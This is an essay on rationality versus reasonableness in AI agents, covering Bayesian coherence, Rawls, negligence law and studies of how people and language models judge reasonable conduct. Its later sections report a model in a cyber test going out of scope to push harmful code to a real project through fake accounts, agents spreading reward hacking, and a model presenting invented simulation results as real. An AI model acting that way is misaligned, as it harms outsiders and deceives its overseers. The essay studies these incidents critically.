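Agents also need to change their probabilities when they learn something. Suppose the booking agent thinks there is a 0.2 chance of a strike. The airline would send a warning email with probability 0.8 if a strike were coming, and 0.2 otherwise. When the email arrives, *Bayes' rule* multiplies the earlier probability of each possibility by the probability of the email in that case, giving 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for a strike and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for no strike. These are equal, so the new probability of a strike is 0.5.

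Filbry and colleagues tested this in two games. In Twenty Questions, a model identified an animal by asking yes-or-no questions, and the researchers compared its final probabilities with those implied by its own answers about each question. In ProteinWorld, which they invented, a model had to classify an imaginary protein from experimental results. They gave the model all the necessary probabilities, so there was a right answer.

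Without step-by-step reasoning, all five open models updated their probabilities badly. By the end of each game, they gave the correct answer over 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian player did. The three models that could also reason before answering improved greatly when they did so. Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal player in the simple version of ProteinWorld, and its probabilities in Twenty Questions were mostly coherent for up to ten questions.

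A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula and requires simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without a hint but, having no way to run a simulation, sometimes reported made-up results as real. When it could write and run Python code, it ran a proper simulation and matched the ideal player. Judging the model only by its attempts without code would therefore underrate its grasp of probability, though inventing results was a serious fault of another kind.

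An agent's current probabilities should also agree with what it expects to think later. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calls a model coherent over time if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after its next update. Suppose an agent's probability of a delay is 0.6. It thinks an email tomorrow is equally likely to bring bad news, which would raise the probability to 0.9, or good news, which would lower it to 0.5. The average of those two is 0.7, so the agent is not coherent over time, because it already expects to become more confident of a delay.

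A trader can profit from this too. The trader buys a $1 ticket on a delay from the agent today for 60 cents and sells it back tomorrow, gaining 30 cents if the news is bad and the price is 90 cents, or losing 10 if the news is good and the price is 50. The trader also makes an even 20-cent bet with the agent that the news will be good. Either way, the trader gains 10 cents overall. Reason and colleagues show that when the two predictions differ by D, the largest guaranteed loss that can be imposed on the agent is D/(1 + D) of its wealth. Here D is 0.1, so the share is about 9%.

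Their experiments concern statistical models that approximate Bayesian updating and choose which data to collect next. Several standard formulas for this choice are equivalent if a model is coherent over time, but for every approximate model they studied, the formulas often led to different choices. How much this mattered depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were, so they treat incoherence as a warning that a decision may be affected. They also cite earlier evidence that large language models are not coherent over time when they learn from examples in a prompt.

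### Computer-checked proofs

By 2026 AI systems were also writing computer-checked proofs in mathematics. A small program called a proof checker confirms that every step in such a proof follows from the axioms or earlier steps. If the formal statement expresses the intended theorem and the checker works correctly, the theorem is proved, even if the system that wrote the proof is unreliable. These proofs are very strong evidence that AI systems can find valid deductions, and they show that these systems can do more than imitate the look of an argument.

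Machine-checked proofs are much weaker evidence that a model's beliefs are consistent. The checker rejects invalid steps, so the finished proof doesn't show how many mistakes the model made along the way. No such program checks a model's answers about flights or stock prices. A proof is also a single document with fixed axioms, and every agent that contributes to it must use the same definitions. The forecasting tests deliberately removed this kind of shared context by asking each question in a new conversation. A model could therefore prove a theorem correctly and still give two customers probabilities that are inconsistent with each other.

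A very long proof that no computer has checked is like the book in the preface paradox, because mathematicians may have good reason to believe each step but also to suspect a mistake somewhere. Computer checking resolves the paradox for mathematics by removing the small doubt about each step, which leaves almost no doubt about the whole proof.

Most of the booking agent's beliefs cannot be proved, but the agent can still keep a shared record of them. Filbry and colleagues recommend that AI systems used in science keep an explicit list of their current probabilities that people can inspect and that carries over between conversations. With such a list, two employees asking about the same flight in separate chats would at least get answers based on the same probability.

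## Practical reasonableness in philosophy, law and ordinary speech

The six-dollar agent booked a colleague on a trip with four connections and a 3 a.m. arrival, and a shared list of probabilities would not help that colleague. Many people would call the booking unreasonable without being sure that it is irrational, so "reasonable" seems to carry some extra meaning. Philosophers disagree about what that meaning is, courts have had to apply the word anyway, and psychologists have tested how people use it.

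### Fair terms with other people

Sibley (1953) complained in *The Rational versus the Reasonable* that most moral philosophers assumed "rational" and "reasonable" were synonyms. In Sibley's example, two people have equally strong claims to a sum of money, such as the commission on a sale, and one of them is in a position to keep all of it. If that person wants money and doesn't care about the other, keeping it may be an intelligent way to get what they want, but it is still unreasonable. If we know that people are rational, we know only that they will pursue their ends intelligently, whatever those are. If we know that they are reasonable, we also know that they will consider how their conduct affects others and will act on principles that others could accept as a basis for discussion.

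The American political philosopher John Rawls built a theory of justice around the distinction between the reasonable and the rational. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) describes reasonable people as ready to propose fair terms of cooperation, or to accept them when others propose them. They also keep to those terms, even against their own interests, provided that others can be relied on to do the same. Rational people advance their own good. When someone in a strong bargaining position makes a greedy offer, we may call it perfectly rational but unreasonable. For example, the last hotel with a free room during a storm might charge ten times its usual price.

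Rawls thinks cooperation requires people to be both rational and reasonable. People with no ends of their own would have nothing to gain from it, and people who cared only about their own ends would cheat whenever it benefited them. When the two qualities conflict, he gives priority to the reasonable. His best-known thought experiment combines them by having representatives agree on principles of justice without knowing the class, talents or religion of the people they represent. Each representative is rational and tries to get the best deal for those people. Their ignorance makes the agreement reasonable too, because none of them can shape the principles to favor the people they represent.

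The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *John Rawls* adds that reasonable citizens accept what Rawls called the burdens of judgement, which means they accept that questions of religion and morality are hard and that conscientious people with different lives will answer them differently. Reasonable citizens therefore don't use the power of the state to impose their own answers.

Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, so applying his account to a plane ticket is a stretch. If we do apply it, the fault in the six-dollar booking lies in the terms between the charity and its staff. It would be unfair to ask the traveller to accept a rule that employees lose a night's sleep whenever this saves any money. The finance officer who benefits from the rule would probably reject it for their own trips. This criticism no longer applies if the traveller is spending their own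 money and nobody else is affected, but the booking would still be silly.

### Practical wisdom

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes people of practical wisdom as able to deliberate well about what is good for their lives as a whole, not just in one respect such as health. He distinguishes this from cleverness, which is the ability to hit whatever target one has set oneself. Cleverness is admirable if the target is noble and "mere smartness" if the target is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness.

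The six-dollar agent is clever and may have searched thousands of itineraries, but it considered only the fare. A wise assistant would have thought about what the trip was for, even when booking for someone who lived alone and paid their own way.

Aristotle also thought that young people could be good at geometry but seldom had practical wisdom, because that takes experience of particular cases. In discussing equity earlier in the same work, he says that laws are general, so they sometimes give a bad result in a case the lawmaker did not foresee. A fair judge then decides as the lawmaker would have if they had known about it. An agent with this ability would read the charity's instruction about cheap fares in the same way.

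The weakness of this account is that it provides no procedure for finding the right choice. Aristotle defines that choice partly by what a practically wise person would choose, which helps only those who can already recognise such a person.

### Responding to reasons

Another approach starts with reasons, meaning considerations that count in favour of something. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a rational creature as one with "the capacity to recognize, assess, and be moved by reasons", a description that *Desires, Motives, and Reasons* (Copp and Sobel, 2002) quotes and examines. On this view, an ideally rational person comes to intend something when she judges that she has sufficient reason to, and gives up the intention when she judges that she doesn't.

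Irrationality in Scanlon's sense depends on the person's own judgement, which may be wrong. If the six-dollar agent concluded that a lost night's sleep outweighed the saving and then booked the journey anyway, Scanlon would call this irrational. But if the agent never treated the lost sleep as a reason, its booking agrees with its judgement. It has overlooked a good reason, which is a fault but not irrationality in Scanlon's sense. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Scanlon among the philosophers who reserve "rational" for coherence, even though his definition mentions reasons.

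Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord defend a more demanding view, on which rationality means responding correctly to the reasons one's evidence makes available. The agent's evidence included the arrival time and the meeting time, so by this standard it was irrational regardless of what it judged.

Fogal and Worsnip use "reasonableness" as another name for this kind of rationality, so they use the word much more broadly than Rawls does. They imagine Talia, who intends to count the blades of grass in her garden, though she gets no great pleasure from it, it serves no purpose, and she has better things to do. She is unreasonable in their sense although she treats nobody unfairly. Broome (2021) complains in *Rationality versus normativity* that philosophers often fail to separate what rationality requires from what people ought to do. He criticises Bernard Williams, for example, for supposing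 that anyone who insists that a selfish or cruel person has a reason to behave better must be accusing that person of irrationality.

Hooker (2022), in *Rationality, reasons, and rules*, thinks it is a failure of rationality to give no weight to other people's worthwhile goals except as a means to one's own. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about what happens to him on every day except Tuesday. This indifference is arbitrary. If rationality can require the man to count his Tuesday interests although he doesn't care about them, Hooker says, it is not such a big step to requiring him to count other people's interests too.

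The step to other people's goals seems bigger than that, because Tuesday's toothache will still be the man's own. Hooker accepts that the line between one's own goals and other people's is not arbitrary, and claims only that other people's goals must have some weight. Some weight would be enough for the booking agent, because a person can think a colleague's sleep is worth more than six dollars without valuing it as highly as their own.

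### The reasonable person in law

Judges have to settle what counts as reasonable, because they must decide who pays for harm. In the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer had built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, but he said he would chance it. The stack caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgement and should not suffer for lacking great intelligence. The court rejected this argument and held him to the care that a person of ordinary prudence would take.

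The legal *reasonable person* is an external standard. Someone who took less care than this imaginary person would have taken is negligent, however hard they tried. Courts adjust the standard in some cases, comparing children with other children of the same age, for example, and surgeons with competent surgeons.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the standard as a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man who looked after it was away. He had been gone for 21 hours. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P of an accident, the size L of the loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is negligent if they skip a precaution when

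B < P × L.

Suppose the charity has a van with a worn tyre. A new tyre costs $100. Without it, there is a 2% chance of an accident that does $10,000 of harm to somebody else. The expected harm is 0.02 × $10,000 = $200, which is more than $100, so the charity is negligent if it keeps the old tyre. If the chance were 1%, the expected harm would equal the price of the tyre. At 0.5%, the expected harm would be $50, and the charity would not be negligent under the formula.

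This calculation assumes that a new tyre removes the risk completely. The cost of the tyre should be compared with the expected harm it prevents. If the tyre only reduced the risk from 2% to 1.2%, it would prevent 0.008 × $10,000 = $80 of expected harm, which would not justify spending $100.

The formula looks like ordinary expected utility, and the legal scholar Richard Posner argued in 1972 that much of negligence law follows this economic logic. But the charity pays for the tyre, while a stranger would suffer the accident. A charity that cared only about its own money, and had no fear of being sued, would keep the old tyre even if the expected harm were a million dollars. Hand's formula gives the stranger's loss the same weight as the charity's own. Even the most calculating version of legal reasonableness therefore requires impartiality, which instrumental rationality does not.

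Other scholars think the reasonable person expresses the norms of a community. In the United States, jurors usually decide whether someone was negligent, and judges generally ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done, without giving them a formula. Jurors draw on what people expect of one another. If the chance of an accident were 0.9%, the expected harm would be $90 and the charity would not be negligent under the formula. A jury could easily decide that it was, reasoning that nobody should drive a van on a tyre they know to be bad.

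This view describes jury decisions more accurately than the formula does, but the formula explains more clearly why a precaution is worth taking. The two rarely disagree about easy cases, even ones no one would sue over, such as a bad flight. Suppose a sleepless traveller has a 10% chance of ruining a meeting worth $2,000 to the charity. The expected loss is $200 and the precaution costs $6, so the formula favours taking it. This view does too, since few employers would expect staff to make such a journey.

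### What people mean by the two words

Most of these accounts make assumptions about how people use the words. Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) tested these assumptions in *Folk standards of sound judgment*, using large collections of text and many experiments.

They first asked 239 people for three words to describe someone who behaves rationally, and three for someone who behaves reasonably. Participants described both as thoughtful, calm and intelligent, and "reasonable" was among the most common descriptions of the rational person, as "rational" was of the reasonable person. But they more often described the rational person as logical, analytical and unemotional, and the reasonable person as honest, kind and fair. In another study, participants expected a rational person to search all the alternatives for the best one, and a reasonable person to settle for an option that was good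 enough. An earlier review of the academic literature, *Delineating The Reasonable And Rational For Humans* (2014), similarly found two related ideas with a grey area between them.

For the text analyses, Grossmann and colleagues collected the nouns that most often followed each word. The largest body of text they used was online news, with more than five billion words. Coders who did not know the hypothesis marked which nouns concerned an individual or an abstraction and which, like "precaution", concerned other people or changing circumstances.

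| Source | Individual or abstract: "rational" | Individual or abstract: "reasonable" | Context: "rational" | Context: "reasonable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 33% | 6% | 4% | 40% |
| Soap operas | 36% | 23% | 10% | 28% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | 89% | 38% | 43% | 72% |

Books in Spanish and Portuguese and a collection of Russian texts showed the same pattern. Stock legal phrases such as "reasonable doubt" probably explain part of the difference in the news and the court opinions. The gaps were smaller in soap operas, which are a useful check. The difference in individual or abstract nouns could have been due to chance.

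They also compared how "the" and "a" were used in the news. "The" was 1.41 times as likely to come before phrases such as "rational thing to do" as before the same phrases with "reasonable", while "a" was 3.84 times as likely to come before the "reasonable" versions. People seem to think that a situation has one rational choice but several reasonable ones.

### Sharing ten dollars

In a Dictator Game, one player divides $10 with a stranger, who has to accept the split. Participants in three studies expected a reasonable person to give 7% to 20% more than a rational person, which appears to mean 70 cents to $2 of the $10. The amount participants said they themselves would give usually fell between the two.

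The size of the effect depended on the design. The choice of word accounted for about 28% of the relevant variation in answers when Canadian students answered for both kinds of person, and 9.5% in a similar study of online workers. When each online worker answered about only one kind, the figure was 2.7%. Asking people about both words together probably encourages them to find a contrast.

The effect on people's own stated choices was smaller still. In one study, 1,116 people recalled a time when somebody had acted either reasonably or rationally, then said how much of $10 they would give away. The average was $4.28 in the "reasonable" group and $3.96 in the "rational" group. This difference is real but small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, so the two groups overlapped almost completely. About 10% of the "reasonable" group and 14% of the "rational" group would have given nothing.

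Expectations differed much more in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers asked 387 people which option each kind of person would choose:

| | Defect | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Rational person | 197 (51%) | 190 (49%) |
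| Reasonable person | 84 (22%) | 303 (78%) |

The paper gives an effect size of 0.14 (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1), but the counts give about 0.30 if the two rows are compared directly. The reported figure may instead describe how closely each participant's two answers were related.

The first row counts against the claim that ordinary people share the game theorist's idea of rationality. A rational player who cares only about their own payoff always defects in a single game, but participants were almost evenly split. The experiment suggests that people expect more concern for others from a reasonable person than from a rational one, but don't expect the rational person to be wholly selfish.

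Participants also tended to choose a rational agent to act for them and a reasonable one to act for the other side. This held in the economic games and in a further study of legal disputes, negotiations and management decisions, where, for example, they chose between a very rational and a very reasonable attorney. In the further study, the preference for a reasonable person on the other side was much clearer than the preference for a rational one on their own.

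Similarly, the charity may want its booking agent to be rational when haggling with an airline, but the traveller, who has to live with the result, would prefer the agent to be reasonable.

### Is the word too vague?

Rawls declines to define "reasonable" and "rational", and says we gather their meaning from how he uses them. Scanlon bases his moral theory on the idea of reasonableness. In his theory, an act is wrong, roughly, if principles that nobody could reasonably reject rule it out.

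Gibbard's *Reasons to Reject Allowing* (2003) shows how little the idea of reasonable rejection may settle. In his example, settlers divide new land fairly for ranching, and then oil turns up under a few of the ranches. The owners of those ranches say that the oil goes with the land. Their neighbours reply that nobody was thinking about oil when they divided the land, so everyone should share the oil. Presumably at most one side can reasonably reject the other's proposal. Saying that people can reasonably reject a principle that gives them less than they are due doesn't settle which side that is, because the ranchers disagree about what each of them is due.

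"Reasonable" can mean either "supported by reasons" or "as accommodating as one should be". Gibbard points out that we would not normally call someone unreasonable for conceding too much, even in a negotiation with the devil, although they may have excellent reasons to concede less.

The vagueness of "reasonable" is not by itself a serious objection to using it as a standard, because the word still has clear cases, as "tall" does. Some bookings are clearly unreasonable, and when several are reasonable, a tester can accept any of them. The more exact standards also depend on judgement. Someone has to estimate P and L in Hand's formula, and decide which outcomes count as the same before an agent can fail a test of expected utility maximisation.

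The circularity is a bigger problem, at least for a philosopher who hopes to derive right and wrong from what is reasonable. Someone checking a travel booking can take some morality for granted, including that saving six dollars doesn't justify ruining a colleague's night.

### Culture and bad customs

"Reasonable" may mean only what is normal in a particular community, since communities differ about how late a guest may arrive and who should pay for dinner. Grossmann and colleagues repeated two of their studies in Pakistan, with bank employees, street merchants and villagers who relied mostly on barter, to see whether the contrast between "reasonable" and "rational" was peculiar to North America. These participants also associated "reasonable" with concern for others, and expected a reasonable person to give away more than a rational one. The difference in expected giving was clear among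 the merchants and villagers. Among the bank employees it was small enough to be due to chance, and more educated participants saw less of a difference.

A later review, *Metajudgment*, concludes that people's standards of good judgement are largely consistent across cultures, but that the same person uses different standards in different situations. This supports the view that the contrast between rational and reasonable is widespread, but it doesn't show that people agree about what is fair. Two communities may both think that a reasonable guest considers the host, but disagree about who should pay.

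A shared custom can also be a bad one. English courts long allowed a husband who killed after finding his wife in adultery to be convicted of manslaughter instead of murder. In the nineteenth century, they began to explain such allowances by what would make a "reasonable man" lose control, which made a brutal custom look neutral.

Reasonable conduct can differ from common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided if they had carried working radios. Hardly any tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. "Reasonable" doesn't have to mean "typical" in ordinary speech either. The students in Grossmann and colleagues' Dictator Game expected a reasonable person to give more than the average student would.

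Rawls's account offers another reply, since customs that depend on one group's power over another are not fair terms among equals. Rawls himself warned that political philosophy can be misused to defend an unjust status quo. These replies assume that reasonableness is more than custom, so they don't help those who think the reasonable person simply expresses community norms. On any view, the judges and jurors come from the community whose customs are in question.

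### Is it rationality plus concern for others?

Economists can describe a generous person as someone whose utility function includes other people's welfare. If reasonable people are just rational people with such preferences, we don't need a separate standard of reasonableness. *Finding Reasons for being Reasonable* (2015) makes a related criticism of Rawls, that his own arguments make the reasonable look derived from the rational. Rawls denies that he ever meant to derive it, but he admits that he was wrong, in an earlier book, to describe his theory as part of the theory of rational choice.

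The simplest version of the proposal fails. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other player gets nothing. Let an agent's utility be its own payoff plus w times the other player's.

- If the other player cooperates, cooperating gives 3 + 3w and defecting gives 5. The agent cooperates only if w is above 2/3.
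- If the other player defects, cooperating gives 5w and defecting gives 1 + w. The agent defects only if w is below 1/4.

No value of w makes the agent cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, which is roughly what people call reasonable. In two of Grossmann and colleagues' studies, participants judged players over two rounds. When a player had cooperated and the other had not, participants thought defecting in the next round was both more rational and more reasonable than cooperating again. When a player had defected against someone who cooperated, participants thought defecting again and switching to cooperation were about equally rational, but only switching was reasonable.

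Participants in one of these studies also rated kindness. They rated punishing a defector, or making amends after defecting, as reasonable but not especially kind, and plain cooperation as more kind than reasonable. People therefore don't use "reasonable" to mean "kind".

A more complicated utility function does better. Suppose the agent dislikes inequality and subtracts half the difference between the two payoffs from its own. Against a cooperator, it gets 3 from cooperating and 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 from defecting, so it cooperates. Against a defector, it gets 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it defects. Economists have proposed many preferences of this kind, and one of them could probably fit any given consistent pattern of reasonable behaviour.

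The separate standard is still necessary, because decision theory gives no reason to subtract half the difference rather than add it. An agent that enjoyed inequality could satisfy the axioms just as well. The charity could include the traveller's sleep in its booking agent's utility function, but it would first have to decide how much money a night's sleep is worth and whether a junior employee's sleep counts for as much as the director's.

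## Do AI agents behave reasonably?

A tester can check whether an agent's preferences are coherent by comparing its answers with one another and using a theorem to determine whether they pass. Checking whether an agent gives enough weight to a colleague's sleep requires an outside standard, such as the opinions of human judges, the standard an employer sets for its staff, or the law, because no theorem determines how much a night's sleep is worth.

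None of these sets an exact threshold. In *McCullough v. State*, a 1983 Nevada case, a trial judge told jurors that proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" was about seven and a half on a scale of zero to ten. The state's supreme court reversed the decision, holding that reasonable doubt is qualitative and that putting a number on it would probably confuse people.

### A legal standard for machines

*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) discusses that case and still proposes that AI researchers adopt the law's standard as an explicit goal. Rane treats intelligence and reasonableness as separate qualities, since a person can have plenty of one and little of the other. Researchers mostly count a model's mistakes, but Rane thinks the kind of mistake matters too. If the booking agent confuses two flights that leave ten minutes apart, a colleague can understand the error and work around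 it, but nobody will be prepared for the agent to reserve a room in a hotel that does not exist.

Laws often use such a standard instead of a rule. A rule such as "No driving above 25 miles per hour" is easy to apply, while a standard such as "No driving at excessive speed in bad weather" takes judgement but covers situations that nobody thought to list.

Two of Rane's cases bear directly on agents. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for information that its chatbot had made up, because customers could reasonably take it to be true. The ruling did not depend on what the chatbot "meant". In *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), a company had a young man clean coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit heater. A rat ran out of one machine with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. Nobody could have foreseen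 the rat, but the company was still liable because an explosion was a foreseeable kind of accident. Rane concludes that a developer who knows its model behaves erratically cannot excuse the harm by saying that nobody could have predicted the particular error.

Rane would not apply the standard of reasonableness to every system. A program that plays Go or predicts the shapes of proteins is useful because it finds solutions people would not, and it can do little harm if it stays within that task. What counts as reasonable also varies from place to place. A system built in the United States to spot poachers from the air in African parks might not distinguish them from farmers shooting predators that attack their livestock.

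The proposal is more useful for deciding who should pay for an accident than for testing a model before one happens. Courts compare a defendant with a person in similar circumstances, but an agent's circumstances are unusual. It may forget yesterday's conversation, and it can send a thousand emails before anyone reads the first. A level of care that would be reasonable in a clerk might be reckless in such an agent. Rane partly allows for this by treating the human standard as a minimum.

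Designers have usually given a machine an objective and had it find efficient means. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook definition of a rational agent, now recommends that machines remain uncertain about what people want and try to find out. Such an agent would ask the charity whether it really wanted to save six dollars if that meant a colleague lost sleep. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, think this is an improvement but not enough, because people sometimes want pointless or bad things. They argue that a machine should respond to reasons for and against the ends themselves, and that one that doesn't is not really intelligent, however well it satisfies people's preferences.

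That last claim conflicts with Rane's two scales, which are more convenient for testing because they let us call a model both clever and unreasonable. Wright and Sparks are right that an agent that only carries out wishes will carry out foolish ones. But the charity would also need a way to check the agent's opinions about what is worth doing before letting it act on them.

### Negligence, consent and hidden fees

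One check is whether a model's opinions about reasonable conduct match those of ordinary people. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three studies of human judgement with language models in place of the human participants, collecting nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Each decision came from a new session, so a model could not adjust its answers to fit earlier ones. In the main version, the model played a particular person, such as a 61-year-old homeowner with a high school education. Arbel was mostly interested in whether changing a story moved the models' answers in the same direction as people's.

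In the negligence study, first carried out by the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger, participants read about accidents that someone could have prevented by taking a precaution. In each story, either 90% or 10% of people took that precaution, and it was either cheap or expensive. Their answers gave a negligence score on a 21-point scale. The table shows how many points each change added.

| | Precaution is common | Precaution is cheap |
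|---|---|---|
| People | 4.98 | 1.11 |
| Models playing a person | 9.71 | 4.41 |
| Models playing no one | 8.50 | 6.75 |

Both people and models gave more weight to what others do than to cost, although the effect of cost on people was small enough to be due to chance. Of the seven models in this study, only Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed this order when playing a person. Arbel takes the shared order as a sign that the models have learned how people actually judge, because legal textbooks emphasise cost and treat custom as mere evidence.

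The sizes of the effects make this less clear. Custom affected people's answers about 4.5 times as much as cost did, but the ratio was only 2.2 for models playing a person and 1.3 for models answering as themselves. Arbel suggests that the models may have absorbed some of the textbook view, or that the human study was too small to detect a real concern with cost. The charity's booking agent would normally answer as itself, and in that condition the models' weighting of custom against cost differed most from people's.

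The second study was about consent. A customer buys something mainly to earn reward points and plans to give the item away. In one version the clerk lies about what the item is, and in the other about whether it earns points. People said the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they also said the customer who heard it had consented more. Seven of the eight models matched this odd pattern on consent, and seven matched people on importance. On a seven-point scale, however, people rated consent 1.04 higher for the lie about points than for the lie about the item, while the models rated it only 0.35 higher. The models rated consent low in both versions. Arbel speculates that safety training makes them cautious about consent.

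The third study described a customer who was promised no fees, then found a charge of $2.99 per payment in the small print. All eight models gave the same answers as people: a court would probably enforce the fee, the customer had only partly consented to it, and it was unfair. Overall, five models' answers were closer to the general public's than to those of a comparison group from Harvard and Yale law schools, but a five-to-three split could easily be chance.

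Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters. This is a serious limitation for a booking agent, which has to weigh money against sleep when everyone agrees that both matter. Agreement with the public is also an imperfect measure of reasonableness. In the tugboat case, the court held owners liable for not carrying radios, even though hardly anyone carried them, and Jaeger's participants might well have excused the owners. Arbel recognises this, and recommends the method for finding out what people think, leaving judges to decide whether people are right.

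### One benchmark, several meanings

The benchmark by Zhou and colleagues covers six areas: psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and collective behaviour. Many of its tests are questionnaires written for people. The instructions tell a model to act like a survey participant and rate its agreement with statements such as "I frequently examine my feelings". The benchmark counts agreement as a sign of rationality, and does the same when a model says that it suppresses its emotions or enjoys hard thinking.

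Other parts test logic, resistance to well-known biases and the ability to find the best strategy in a game. The results combine self-description, logical consistency, coherent choice and efficiency, and a model can easily do well in one area and badly in another. Most models scored below people in the game theory section, which counts defection as rational even when a game is repeated a fixed number of times. Nearly all scored above people in the collective games, which reward efficient cooperation. The same cooperative habits may explain both results.

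Little in the benchmark corresponds to practical reasonableness. In one game, players can put tokens into a common pool that benefits everyone, and a player gets a higher rationality score the more tokens it keeps. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Llama 2, are also old by now. Still, they rated all sorts of risks as more serious than people did, but when asked what they would do, they often showed less caution than those ratings suggested.

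### Work samples

An employer can test an agent by giving it work instead of a questionnaire. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, did this with tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that ordinary benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, whereas real work requires someone to gather context, use tools and cope with complications. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

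Newer models were available by November, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in that round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, despite being roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

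Some of these faults are failures of judgement. An agent has to notice which finding matters most to a reader, for example, and calculation doesn't help if it is looking at the wrong thing. Other lost marks may reflect a lack of skill, which is no more unreasonable in a model than in a new employee. The tasks all come from one research office and mostly test the quality of the work, so they provide little evidence of how a model treats people who get in its way.

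### An attack on a stranger

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions for such tests as deliberately permissive, with internet access and some safety filters off. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted harmful code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted, but Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

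The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", which suggested that it thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They either let the model continue, with simulated tools that could not reach the internet, or asked it questions about the situation.

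With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that attacking would be harmful and out of scope, but it attacked anyway when it continued the task. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 runs out of 25. Three attacks are still alarming, although people usually give an agent such orders in its instructions, where they might have had more effect than in a summary.

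Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Careless reasoning alone would probably have produced some errors in the other direction.

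Another possibility is that the model did not think about the maintainer until someone asked. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. If the question itself prompted the thought, the separate answers are a poor guide to what the model considered while working. That would hardly excuse the attack. The farmer in *Vaughan v Menlove* was liable even though he said he had used his best judgement about the haystack, and the same defence is no stronger for an agent that had a page of warnings in front of it.

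Neither explanation requires incoherent preferences. An agent that cared only about completing the task could attack the maintainer and still satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory. If the agent sincerely believed the maintainer was simulated, the attack may have made sense given that belief, but the agent held the belief despite evidence against it, like someone who drinks from a glass that smells of petrol because they have decided it is gin.

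### When everyone else is cheating

Arbel's models gave custom even more weight than people do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid studied what agents do when the custom around them is bad, using 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking here means getting credit for a task by cheating. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and they carried the habit over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

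The agents' behaviour is defensible up to a point, since a new employee who sees a shortcut approved may reasonably conclude that the employer allows it. But rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent the agents from cheating, and an agent using its teammate's experience to learn the rules should have concluded that cheating was not allowed. The agents seem to have copied the behaviour rather than learned the rules from it.

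Conformity can make an agent look reasonable while the agents around it behave well. A booking agent working with careful agents might never choose a 3 a.m. arrival, but testing it only with them would reveal little about what it would do among agents that cut corners. Testing it once alone, once among careful agents and once among careless ones would be more informative.

### What developers ask of a model's judgement

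In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic sets a few absolute prohibitions but otherwise prefers good judgement to fixed rules. It wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. It also suggests that Claude ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position. Courts apply a similar test when they compare a surgeon with competent surgeons.

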